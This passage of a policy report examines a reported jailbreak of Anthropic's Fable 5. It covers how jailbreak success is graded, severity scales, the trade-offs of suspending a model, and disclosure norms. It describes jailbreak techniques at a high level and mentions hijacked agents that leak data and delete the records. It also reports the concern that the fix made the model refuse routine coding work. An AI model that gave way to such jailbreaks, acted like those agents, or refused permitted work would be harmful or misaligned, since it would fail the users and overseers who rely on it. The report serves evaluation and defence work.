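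Moussouris's published description for Luta Security doesn't include how many times Amazon's researchers repeated the direct request that Fable 5 refused, so there is a small chance that the model would have answered it on another try.

### Answers that look harmful but aren't useful

An answer can be long and detailed but still wrong. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time, but most of the answers they got were empty or incoherent. The original researchers had printed part of an answer that appeared to explain how to make a bomb, but the full answers Souly and colleagues got contained nothing usable.

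Souly and colleagues then paid five people to rate 1,361 answers, most of them obtained with one of 17 jailbreaks, and compared the ratings with those of automated graders. The crudest grader counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. On a scale from 0 to 1, it overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average and tended to reverse people's ranking of the jailbreaks by effectiveness. The team's own grader, which gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages ratings of how specific and how convincing the answer is, overstated harmfulness by only 0.01. But a convincing answer can still be false, and the grader may lack the knowledge to detect this.

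Checking whether bomb instructions work is difficult and dangerous. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues avoided the problem by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse ordinary maths and biology questions, used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and compared the answers with those of the original models. They called the share of accuracy lost the "jailbreak tax", so a model that goes from 90% correct to 45% has a tax of 50%.

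One jailbreak cut accuracy in maths by up to 92%, while others barely reduced it. A jailbreak's success at getting answers did not predict how good the answers were. In one case, a model correctly calculated a difference of 20 kilograms in an innocent word problem. After the researchers reworded the problem to be about drug trafficking and jailbroke the model, it answered 7 kilograms.

Jailbreaks can make a model less accurate, but developers can't rely on this effect to protect newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, tested 28 jailbreaks on five of the company's models, using multiple-choice questions mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length. The strongest attack, an automated method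 developed by UK AISI, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by 2%.

Nikolić and colleagues had found no such advantage for stronger models when they compared three sizes of Llama 3.1. The difference may come from the choice of jailbreaks. In the Anthropic experiments, 19 of the 28 jailbreaks hid the request in some kind of code, which the stronger Claude models were better at decoding.

The task also affects how well a jailbroken model performs. When Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test on a task that required the model to act as an agent, a version of Opus 4.6 that doesn't refuse requests lost 40% of its performance on average. So testers shouldn't assume that a jailbroken model's answers are as good as its normal ones, or that they are worse. They need experts to grade answers from the specific jailbreak and task being tested, ideally without knowing which model or prompt produced each answer.

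### Automated graders disagree

Experts are slow and expensive, so most researchers use software to grade the answers, and the result can depend on which grader they choose. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight jailbreaks on three small open models, including one that translates requests into less widely spoken languages. A grader that looked only for refusal phrases counted that jailbreak as successful in 96% of cases, but an AI model that applied the StrongREJECT criteria counted 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

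Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated graders with the majority opinion of three people on 596 answers. One was a classifier trained for this job, and the others were general-purpose AI models with short grading instructions. Gao's figures imply that they would report very different success rates for exactly the same answers:

| Grader | Share of harmful answers it caught | Share of its "harmful" verdicts that were right | Success rate it would report |
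|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | n/a | n/a | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

The general-purpose graders were small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so better ones exist. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used three much larger models as graders. They agreed moderately with each other but hardly with a grader that looks for refusal phrases. Their agreement scores with that grader ranged from 0.07 to 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

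A majority vote among automated graders doesn't reliably confirm a jailbreak. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) used about 6,600 human labels to test four automated graders and found that they did only slightly better than chance. On some kinds of request, the graders agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. The test was harder than ordinary grading because it included only answers that another automated grader had already marked as harmful. The human labellers rated whether the model complied, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. The paper recommends collecting several apparent successes for each request instead of stopping at the first, which may well be a grading error.

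Grading errors are a particular problem when testers compare models. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that how much two common graders differ depends on the model and the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models that both give harmful answers half the time. A grader that is right 80% of the time on each could still produce success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other, if it tends to miss harmful answers from the first and flag harmless ones from the second.

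Amazon's finding on Fable 5 should be easier to grade than most jailbreaks, because testers can check the answers against the known flaws and run any exploit.

### What the public evidence on Fable 5 covers

Nobody has published the records of a reproduction, but there is some public evidence for most of the steps:

| Step | Public evidence on Amazon's finding |
|---|---|
| Fix the system | The model and the week of the tests, but no settings |
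| Run the original prompts | A general description of the requests |
| Repeat | No number of attempts |
| Vary the task | Several flaws in more than one program, but no success rate |
| Grade the answers | Moussouris read the paper and judged the work defensive |
| Compare with other models | Anthropic names the models it tested, but gives no number of attempts |
| Record human work | Moussouris mentions several manual steps |
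| Retest after the fix | Anthropic's block rate, and its account of CAISI's tests |

Several people familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the company worried mainly about Fable 5's ability to write proofs of concept. So the comparison with other models matters most for the one exploit demonstration that Fable 5 produced.

Anthropic says that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, and it names Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. It also says that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could match Fable 5 at identifying the vulnerabilities, the other part of the finding. It does not say whether the smaller models, such as Haiku 4.5, could do this too.

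If Anthropic's results are right, the material in Amazon's report gave an attacker little or no uplift. However, "could produce" may describe a model that succeeds on every attempt or one that succeeds once in 50. It is also unclear whether the other models received the same prompts and the same amount of human help. These differences affect uplift. On Anthropic's own proposed severity scale, a jailbreak scores lower for capability gain if an expert has to sort the good outputs from the bad.

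Some of the flaws were already public, so the models may have seen them or their fixes in training. The flaws that Amazon's researchers planted in new code are a better test of whether a model can find unfamiliar ones, but Anthropic doesn't report results for the two kinds separately.

Anthropic gives much more detail about another comparison, on ExploitBench, which tests how far models can get in exploiting known flaws across 41 environments. It reports that every model used the same testing software, with a limit of 300 turns and three trials in each of two versions of the test. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, then gave all the results and transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified them. It could have an outside group check the Fable 5 comparison in the same way, without publishing any prompts.

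Even a fully documented version would not show what the technique could do on harder code. To find out, testers would need flaws that Opus 4.8 usually misses and Mythos 5 usually finds. Because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model, Mythos 5's results would show roughly what a complete jailbreak of Fable 5 would yield.

Suppose that, out of 40 such flaws, Opus 4.8 finds 5 and Mythos 5 finds 35. If Fable 5 finds 6 with Amazon's technique, the technique has exposed almost none of Mythos 5's extra ability, but if Fable 5 finds 33, the technique has exposed nearly all of it. No one has published a test like this. Amazon's paper may contain a rough version, since its researchers also gave their code to Mythos and Opus, but the flaws in that code may have been too easy to find to show a difference between the models.

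The result of a comparison also depends on when it is made. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before then would have given an attacker a great deal of uplift, but the same answer would give none today because every scanner detects it. Anthropic published its Fable 5 comparison less than three weeks after the shutdown, so the available tools had probably changed little since Amazon's tests.

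### The new classifier and the retest

Anthropic says that when Amazon's technique gets past the new classifier, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It puts the block rate at over 99%, while CyberScoop reported 99.9%. An attacker needs about 69 tries for an even chance of success if 1% of attempts get through, but about 693 if 0.1% do, which gives Anthropic far more opportunities to detect the attack through its monitoring.

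By the same arithmetic as before, testers would need to see a classifier block about 300 attempts in a row to be 95% confident that it blocks more than 99% of such attempts. Anthropic hasn't published how many attempts it made, or whether it tested only the prompts in Amazon's report or new variations as well. A classifier usually does best on examples like those it was trained on, so variations that the developers kept out of the training data would be a much better test of the fix.

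A block rate also means little without the false alarm rate, since a classifier that blocked every request would stop the technique every time. Anthropic has given no figure for the new classifier's extra false alarms, but even a small increase could be annoying. If the classifier wrongly blocked an extra 0.5% of requests, a programmer whose tools send 200 requests a day would have about one a day handled by the weaker Opus 4.8 instead.

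The right way to retest is to test both the old and the new safeguards, as CAISI did. If the same prompts work on the old version and fail on the new one, the testers have reproduced the finding and checked the repair. If they tested only the new version, the prompts could fail because the repair worked, because the technique never worked, or because the testers copied them incorrectly.

CAISI hasn't published its results. Anthropic doesn't say whether CAISI ran Amazon's prompts, how often they worked on the old safeguards, or whether CAISI repeated the comparison with other models. According to Fortune, Moussouris considered the technique easy, so a few hundred runs on each version should not have taken CAISI long.

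## How is severity rated, and what response does it justify?

When officials and Anthropic argued over Fable 5 in June 2026, they had no agreed scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The White House called Amazon's finding very serious, while Anthropic called it minor.

In early July, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

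### The four axes

The person rating a jailbreak scores it on four axes. One is capability gain, Anthropic's term for uplift. The top score of 4 is for output that matches the level of a human expert or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score falls if an attacker needs expertise to sort the good output from the bad. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that a large saving in time, expertise or resources can also make a jailbreak severe, so the information doesn't have to be new.

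Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.

Ease of weaponisation measures how much work it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. According to Resilient Cyber, a jailbreak scores high if it works on the first or second try, and low if it takes skilled prompting and many retries.

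Discoverability measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A technique gets the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. A technique that took specialists months to develop scores zero, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can also score zero.

Expertise in hacking affects the capability gain axis, while expertise in using language models affects the ease of weaponisation axis. A jailbreak that takes a very skilled prompter to run but produces first-rate exploits has high gain and low ease. One that anybody can paste in but that yields only textbook material has low gain and high ease.

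### From scores to a level

The rater adds up the four scores, and the total determines the level. The danger of a jailbreak depends roughly on how much it helps each attacker multiplied by how many attackers can use it. Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic in spirit, so adding the scores is like multiplying the quantities they represent. On this reading, a breadth score of zero for a single vulnerability makes sense, because the logarithm of one is zero.

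This also explains why capability gain needs a special rule. A zero on that axis means the jailbreak gives attackers nothing they didn't already have, however many of them use it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even if it is public, broad and easy to use.

Otherwise, the calculated level is a floor. The rater may raise it but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

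- The jailbreak has produced something severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no way to block the technique soon.
- The jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with other unfixed findings.

Mitchell gives an example from each end of the scale. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4. It rates a harmless example of SQL injection, which means inserting database commands through a web form, as CJS-0 because the example comes from common tutorials.

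### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic shows the effect of a changing baseline with three versions of a hypothetical case in which a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, the flaw in logging software. Two versions are set in December 2021, assuming no other tool or model could find the flaw, and the third is set today.

A technique that found Log4Shell in 2021, and nothing else, would have rated very high on capability gain but zero on breadth. The total might have understated the danger of giving an attacker one of the worst flaws of the decade. This is presumably why Anthropic lets raters raise the severity level for a single severe output, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

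In the present-day version, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, although the model's output is the same. A CJS level therefore needs a date, and perhaps a list of the tools the rater used as the baseline. The rule against lowering a level can only apply within a single assessment, because otherwise the rating could not fall over time, as it does here.

Log4Shell's own severity score hasn't fallen. Beraud (2024), writing for the software company Red Hat, notes that the US standards agency NIST gave the flaw 10 out of 10 on CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws. The two ratings are compatible. A company still running the faulty version is as exposed as it was in 2021, but an attacker who learns this from a jailbroken model could have learned it from a free scanner.

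### Lessons from CVSS

The CVSS score that people usually quote is the base score. FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, defines the base metrics in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification as the characteristics of a flaw that stay constant over time and across users' environments. They cover how easily someone can exploit the flaw and how much damage would result. Separate metrics cover current threats and the particular environment. In its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, FIRST strongly recommends that organisations using the scores include both.

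In practice, many organisations have relied on the base score alone. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that using CVSS severity to choose which flaws to fix was no better than choosing at random. A directive from CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, has since replaced federal repair deadlines based on CVSS with a decision procedure called SSVC. Resilient Cyber prefers to consider whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw, can reach the affected system and could automate the attack.

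CJS is a better starting point than the CVSS base score because two of its axes, capability gain and discoverability, can change with circumstances. But CJS has no axis for where the model is deployed. As Resilient Cyber points out, the same jailbreak is far more dangerous on an agent that controls a company's live systems than on a customer service chatbot.

One way to fill this gap is to rate what the model did. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a seven-level scale for AI agents that attackers have tried to hijack, based on the worst action in the agent's logs. At level 0, the agent does only what its user asked. At level 6, it takes a chain of increasingly severe actions, such as sending private content to an outside address and then deleting the record of sending it. When the researchers applied the scale to an existing set of tests, they found that a defence with a reported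 attack success rate of zero had still let an agent leak something it shouldn't have. A scale like this can rate only actions that have already happened, so it would complement a forecast such as CJS but not replace it.

### The CNAS axes

A few days before Anthropic outlined its scale, CNAS proposed that the government rate jailbreaks on four axes. Universality is whether the jailbreak works for a single prompt, many prompts in one field, or many prompts in several fields. Depth is whether it works for one answer, a longer conversation, or long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content is, from mild or already available material to capabilities that could cause severe harm and are otherwise out of reach. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, from one sophisticated team to anyone who can read a published prompt.

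| What the rater judges | CJS | CNAS | CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks | Impact |
| How widely the technique works | Breadth | Universality | No direct equivalent |
| Whether it survives a long task | No separate axis | Depth | No equivalent |
| How easy it is to use | Ease of weaponisation | Partly diffusion | Exploitability |
| Who can get hold of it | Discoverability | Diffusion | Partly the threat metrics |

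Depth is a useful addition. UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 quickly worked on single questions but never worked reliably on whole long tasks, and a scale that doesn't rate depth can easily miss that difference. CNAS also keeps its four ratings separate, so an official would see that a jailbreak is, for example, broad but shallow. A single level is easier to put in a law or a contract, but it doesn't show which judgements produced it.

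### Rating Amazon's finding

The public evidence supports only a rough severity rating for Amazon's finding, and people who know more than the public disagree on the most important axis.

| Axis | Rating on the public evidence | In dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| CJS: capability gain | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right | Yes. Officials believed that other companies' models lacked these abilities |
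| CJS: breadth | Above zero, since the technique worked on several flaws in more than one program | Partly. Nobody has published tests on harder code |
| CJS: ease of weaponisation | High for the prompt, lower for the exploit code | Yes. Accounts differ on how much of the work people did |
| CJS: discoverability | Zero or the full score, depending on which part of the rule applies | Yes, because of how Anthropic worded the rule |
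| CNAS: universality | Many prompts in one field | Partly. The field may be as narrow as code repair |
| CNAS: depth | At least a short conversation | Unknown for long tasks |
| CNAS: unlocks | Low, or already available | Yes, as for capability gain |
| CNAS: diffusion | One expert team at first, and now an openly described technique | Little |

The discoverability rule can score the same finding two ways. On 11 June, Amazon was a trusted reporter that had kept the technique confidential, which points to a zero. But in *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* (Lyons, 2026), Katie Moussouris describes the technique as a simple three-word prompt. That is about as easy to find as a jailbreak can be, which points to the full score. The full score seems right, because Amazon's discretion couldn't stop other people from thinking of the same three words. Anthropic could fix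 this by giving the zero for confidentiality only to techniques that are also hard to find.

Ease of weaponisation would be easier to rate if we knew how much work it would take to turn Amazon's test scripts into a real attack. *CyberDualEval* (2026) grades requests for proofs of concept on four levels, according to how much more effort someone would need to do unauthorised damage with a minimally adequate answer. Proofs of concept for equally severe flaws can get very different grades, because one might only crash a test program while another might need little more than a target's address. Someone with Amazon's report could apply this scale to the exploit demonstration that Fable 5 produced.

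On CJS, though, the overall result depends almost entirely on capability gain. If Anthropic is right that all the models it tested could do the same, the finding is CJS-0, whatever its other scores. If officials are right that the simple prompt exposed abilities found only in Mythos, the finding could rate high or even critical. The scale would not have settled the June dispute, but it would have made clear that the two sides disagreed about capability gain, which they could have tested, rather than about whether someone had got past the guardrails.

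### When a developer rates its own model

A developer has an incentive to rate jailbreaks of its own models low. Anthropic decides which jailbreaks qualify for its biology bounty by its "sole criteria and discretion". CJS improves on this because outsiders can read the criteria and the developer can't lower a level once it has added up the scores.

But the floor only helps if the scores are fair. The developer has the most discretion over the capability gain score, where a zero cancels all the other scores. The developer can choose which models to compare, and can count a single lucky success by a weaker model as a match.

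Letting someone else score that axis would solve most of the problem. Under CNAS's proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency would try the attack on other companies' models, which is most of the work of measuring uplift. Resilient Cyber would prefer to move the scale itself to an independent body, and suggests OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security risks, as the most natural choice. OWASP is already developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws, called AIVSS. The Resilient Cyber post was written by a founding member of that project, who is not neutral about where the scale should go, but the comparison with software companies that score their own flaws is fair.

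Government raters can also have conflicts of interest. In June, the administration was in a long-running dispute with the company whose model it was judging. Publishing the scores and the reasons for them, but not the jailbreak prompts, would make it harder for either side to distort the rating.

### A baseline that rivals can lower

CJS levels fall as other tools improve, and they often should. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) similarly notes that what counts as an advanced capability today may become ordinary defensive practice. Anthropic's rules have already moved in this direction. The company reported in September that Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Three months earlier, a technique that got Fable 5 to do this kind of work had been part of the reason the model was taken offline.

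A careless rival can also lower the baseline. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, for example, Grok 4.5 was far cheaper to jailbreak than Fable 5. If a jailbroken Grok counts as a tool that attackers already have, then a jailbreak of Fable 5 that yields the same help has no capability gain, and the company with the weakest safeguards sets the standard for everyone. Companies could even cite each other's jailbroken models as the baseline. Anthropic's draft compares a jailbreak with "comparable publicly deployed resources", a phrase that could be read to include or exclude jailbroken models.

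The right baseline for severity depends on the decision. An official considering whether to suspend one model should count everything attackers can use, including jailbroken rivals, because a suspension achieves little if attackers can switch. Jailbroken rivals should be left out when an official is setting rules for the whole industry, because those rules could strengthen the rivals' safeguards too. A rater could report both figures, comparing the model with others as their developers intend them to be used and with the same models after a jailbreak. Anthropic said in June that other public models could find the flaws Amazon reported without a jailbreak, so its claim doesn't depend on other models having weak safeguards.

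### Jailbreaks outside cybersecurity

Anthropic designed CJS only for hacking, so it can't be used to rate a jailbreak that helps someone plan a bombing, as in GAO's tests. Extending the scale to biology or chemistry would be hard because raters can't safely test a recipe for a pathogen the way they can run an exploit on a test machine. They would have to rely on experts' judgement for capability gain, the score that matters most.

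The CNAS axes cover any subject. So does a score from 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for flaws in AI models. In *Jailbreak Evaluation*, 0DIN calculates it as

score = 10 × (0.25 × *BV* + 0.15 × *BM* + 0.3 × *RT* + 0.3 × *FD*)

where *BV* is the share of tested companies whose models are affected, *BM* the share of tested models, *RT* the share of subjects on which the technique works, and *FD* a measure of how dangerous the answers are. Each runs from 0 to 1.

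Anyone can repeat this calculation, but it gives a lot of weight to how many companies are affected. Suppose 0DIN tests 31 models from five companies. A jailbreak that works on only one model, but on every subject and with the most dangerous answers possible, scores about 6.5, while one that works on all 31 models and every subject, with answers only a quarter as dangerous as the first, scores 7.75. The formula has no separate term for uplift.

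CJS has no axis for whether a technique works on other companies' models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) lists this among the things to consider before releasing details of a weakness, and adds that nobody can centrally patch an open-weight model. A technique like Inception, which worked on eight services, would get no extra points for this under CJS, although a rater might be able to raise its level by arguing that some of the affected models can't be fixed soon.

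### Who uses the scale so far

Anthropic seems to have begun using the scale. When it reported finding no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1, it linked to the page that sets out CJS. If "critical" means CJS-4, the statement does not rule out CJS-3 jailbreaks, which Anthropic defines as high severity.

There is little public sign of adoption elsewhere. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among the companies helping to draft CJS, but that doesn't commit them to publishing ratings of their own models. OpenAI has written of "high-severity" jailbreaks, but readers can't tell whether Anthropic would rate the same jailbreaks as high. The Frontier Model Forum's scale also grades capability gain, which may help the two scales converge. Neither a revised CJS nor a CAISI standard for rating jailbreaks appears to have come out by early December 2026.

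Researchers keep inventing other severity measures. Resilient Cyber warned in the summer that the worst outcome would be a separate scale for every developer and regulator, which is roughly what software security had before CVSS.

### Whether to act before the tests are finished

A careful rating takes time, and officials may have to decide what to do before they have one.

The case for suspending a model at once is that officials can reverse a needless suspension the next day, but nobody can undo an attack that has already happened. A simple jailbreak prompt can spread within hours. The developer also controls much of the evidence, and has less reason to share it quickly while its product is still on sale.

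The case for testing a reported jailbreak before suspending the model is that a suspension immediately harms people, including those who use the model to defend their own systems, while attackers may just switch to another model. If officials suspended models over untested claims, developers would also hesitate to report jailbreaks to them, and a company could get a competitor's product withdrawn just by making such a claim.

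Officials also cannot wait for a model without jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber describes a proof, published in June 2026 by the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof supports Anthropic's objection in June to withdrawing a model over any known bypass. It doesn't show that the remaining jailbreaks are easy to find or dangerous.

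A small calculation shows how these considerations trade off. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose a full investigation takes three days, and that a truly dangerous jailbreak would cause $100 million of damage a day if nobody did anything. Officials have four options in the meantime:

- Leave the model alone, at no cost.
- Block a wider range of requests, which costs users $2 million a day and prevents 60% of the damage.
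- Restrict the model to verified users, which costs $8 million a day and prevents 90%.
- Suspend the model, which costs $20 million a day and prevents all of it.

The expected cost of each option is the cost to users plus the remaining damage multiplied by the probability that the jailbreak is dangerous. Over three days, in millions of dollars:

| Option | 1% chance it is dangerous | 10% chance | 50% chance |
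|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | **3** | 30 | 150 |
| Block more requests | 7 | **18** | 66 |
| Restrict users | 24 | 27 | **39** |
| Suspend | 60 | 60 | 60 |

With these figures, suspension is never the cheapest option, even if officials are certain that the jailbreak is dangerous. If the possible damage is ten times larger, suspension becomes the cheapest option once the probability that the jailbreak is dangerous passes 12%. So a drastic response can be reasonable on weak evidence, but only if the harm would be enormous and milder options wouldn't prevent enough of it.

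A quick test can reduce expected costs by millions of dollars. Suppose officials think there is a 10% probability that a jailbreak is dangerous, and they can run a half-day test that correctly flags 90% of dangerous jailbreaks and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If the test flags the jailbreak, the probability rises to 50%, and restricting users becomes the best option. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 1%, and they can leave the model alone. Blocking more requests for all three days without a test has an expected cost of $18 million. Leaving the model alone for half a day and then acting on the test result has an expected cost of about $13 million. Blocking more requests during that half day lowers the expected cost to about $11 million.

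The best choice here is therefore to take a precaution with few downsides at once and run a fast test. The invented figures matter less than they may seem to, because the result mostly depends on the precaution having few downsides and the test being quick and reasonably accurate. It doesn't hold if no such precaution exists or if the test takes weeks. The calculation also leaves out longer-term effects, such as finders and developers who stop reporting.

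A quick test of Amazon's finding would have meant running the reported prompts on Fable 5 and giving the same tasks to Opus 4.8 and a few rival models. Both were possible while Fable 5 was still online. An unnamed official says the government ran its own tests. If it ran them before the order and included other models, its decision was better founded than its critics believe. That still wouldn't explain why it went straight to the most drastic option.

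### Patch, restrict or suspend

The standing process that CNAS proposes would test and rate jailbreaks, keep the rest of the government informed, and authorise public disclosure. CAISI and the NSA would also meet AI developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. CNAS argues that a higher risk should lead to a stronger and faster response, and lists four responses that apply to the model itself.

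| Response | What users lose | Experience with Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the technique | Some harmless requests similar to it | A new classifier took less than three weeks |
| Correct the safeguards more broadly | More harmless requests across the field | Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5 and again for Fable 5.1 |
| Restrict access to verified users | Everything, for those without approval | Mythos 5 returned to over 100 organisations on 26 June |
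| Cut off public access | Everything | Fable 5 was offline for almost three weeks |

A patch is the natural response to a narrow jailbreak, but it may not be ready in time. According to an unnamed official, CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first patch in June. A developer can usually widen the safety margin faster, since Anthropic describes its size as adjustable. Fable 5 sends blocked requests to a weaker model, so widening its margin would have given programmers worse answers to security questions for a few days, but they would not have lost the model.

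Restricting access works only if the developer can tell its users apart, which Anthropic couldn't do in June. It now has a verification programme that gives vetted life scientists a version of Mythos 5.1 with fewer biology safeguards, and in September it was preparing a similar one for cybersecurity. If enough professionals join, officials could ask Anthropic to limit risky features to verified users and leave the rest of the model available.

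CNAS also suggests measures that don't involve the model, such as helping likely targets strengthen their defences. These are slower, but they are the only ones on the list that would help against a jailbroken open-weight model, because its developer can't patch or withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

### Three proposals in Congress

The June order rested on export-control law, which Congress did not write with jailbreaks in mind. By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to give the government more direct powers over leading AI models. None has become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them that day in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

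| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan, revised version | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for harm to third parties from models' unintended actions |

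Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would probably have done little to prevent the June dispute. Anthropic says the government had approved the release of Fable 5, and Amazon's researchers tested the model only after it came out. A regulator needs a way to reassess a model when somebody finds a new jailbreak, and a range of responses short of blocking the model.

The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could help more with verification. An evaluator already working inside Anthropic could have run Amazon's prompts on the exact version in question within hours and looked up which classifiers the prompts triggered. The draft act would also let the government require limits on how fast models' capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so officials would have to handle the next few jailbreaks without them even if Congress passed the act soon.

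The FRONTIER Act has no binding standards, so its regulator would have to decide what counts as dangerous, which makes an agreed severity scale more important. Under the SAFE AI Act's liability rule, if a user jailbreaks a model and it attacks somebody, the courts might have to decide whose intentions count, because the user intended the attack and the developer didn't.

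## How much should be disclosed, when and to whom?

Someone who finds a jailbreak can disclose it to the developer of the affected model, other developers whose models may share the weakness, governments, or the public. Even a regulator with new powers over AI models could do little about a jailbreak that nobody had reported to it. A developer needs the exact prompts to test a fix properly, but publishing them would help criminals.

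### What each audience needs

The affected developer needs everything the finder has, including the prompts, the settings, the full conversations and the number of attempts. Telling the developer carries little risk of misuse, because the developer can already run its own model without safeguards.

Fixing a reported bypass can also cause harm. Katie Moussouris argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that "fixing" Amazon's finding had slowed down people who protect software, because Fable 5 now sends more routine coding and debugging to the weaker Opus 4.8. She added that every US developer is now under pressure to adopt oversensitive guardrails so that the government doesn't single it out. When a reported bypass turns out to be harmless, it may be better to allow the behaviour openly, as Anthropic later did with source-code checks in Fable 5.1.

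Other developers need the technique and a few examples to try on their own models, but they rarely need the dangerous answers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) notes that a developer may also revise its safety framework after learning about risks that another has found. But every extra copy of a jailbreak can leak, and a rival might advertise the weakness. The finder usually has to notify the other developers. Longpre and colleagues found that eight of the 12 reporting systems they compared coordinate with other organisations in some way, but that recipients don't share reports by default.

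Different government officials need different information. A tester at CAISI needs the prompts, while a cabinet secretary needs to know how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, whether anyone is using it, and when the developer expects to block it. The main danger, as in June, is that senior officials act on an incomplete account. An intelligence agency might prefer to keep a jailbreak of a foreign model secret and use it.

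The public includes companies that have built agents on the model. They should hear early that a safeguard is weak, because they can limit what their agents are allowed to do. Researchers want the prompts so they can check the claim, but attackers want them too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons and attack planning.

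### Do fixed deadlines work for jailbreaks?

People who find software flaws often set a date on which they will publish them, whether or not the company has fixed them. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90. A deadline stops a company from keeping a report hidden. The practice works partly because users can protect themselves once a patch exists, and they need some details to know whether they are exposed.

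A 45-day deadline looks long enough for a developer to block a single jailbreak technique, since Anthropic blocked one in 18 days in June 2026. The deadline would sometimes be too short to fix a general weakness, such as the one that led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak.

Publishing the full prompt when the deadline expires does little to help most users of a hosted model protect themselves, because they have nothing to install. The developer's fix is also incomplete, so the number of successful attacks still depends on how many people know the technique. If a new classifier blocks 99% of attempts and a thousand readers try the published prompt ten times each, they will get about 100 answers. The developer's monitoring would catch some of these people, but probably not all of them before they had read the answer.

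Disclosure is harder still when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. If eight companies each have an independent 80% chance of fixing it in time, there is only a 17% chance that all eight will. CERT/CC faced this problem with the Inception jailbreak, when some companies got much less notice than others. No deadline can make it safe to publish a jailbreak of an open-weight model, because some people will keep running old copies. But publication may matter less for these models, since anyone with the weights can try to remove the safeguards altogether.

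So the disclosure deadline used for software only partly suits jailbreaks. A finder could promise to publish, on a fixed date, that a jailbreak exists, how broad it is, how often it succeeds, which models it affects and whether retests show that the fix works. This would put almost as much pressure on the developer as full publication. The finder could withhold the exact prompts until they no longer work on any major hosted model. Since the slowest company could then delay publication of the prompts for everyone, the finder should at least be free to give them to independent testers after the deadline.

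Minor jailbreaks don't need this much caution. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could match Amazon's results, publishing Amazon's report now would barely help attackers and would let outsiders check both companies' accounts.

### What finders and developers do now

Practice ranges from posting everything to publishing nothing:

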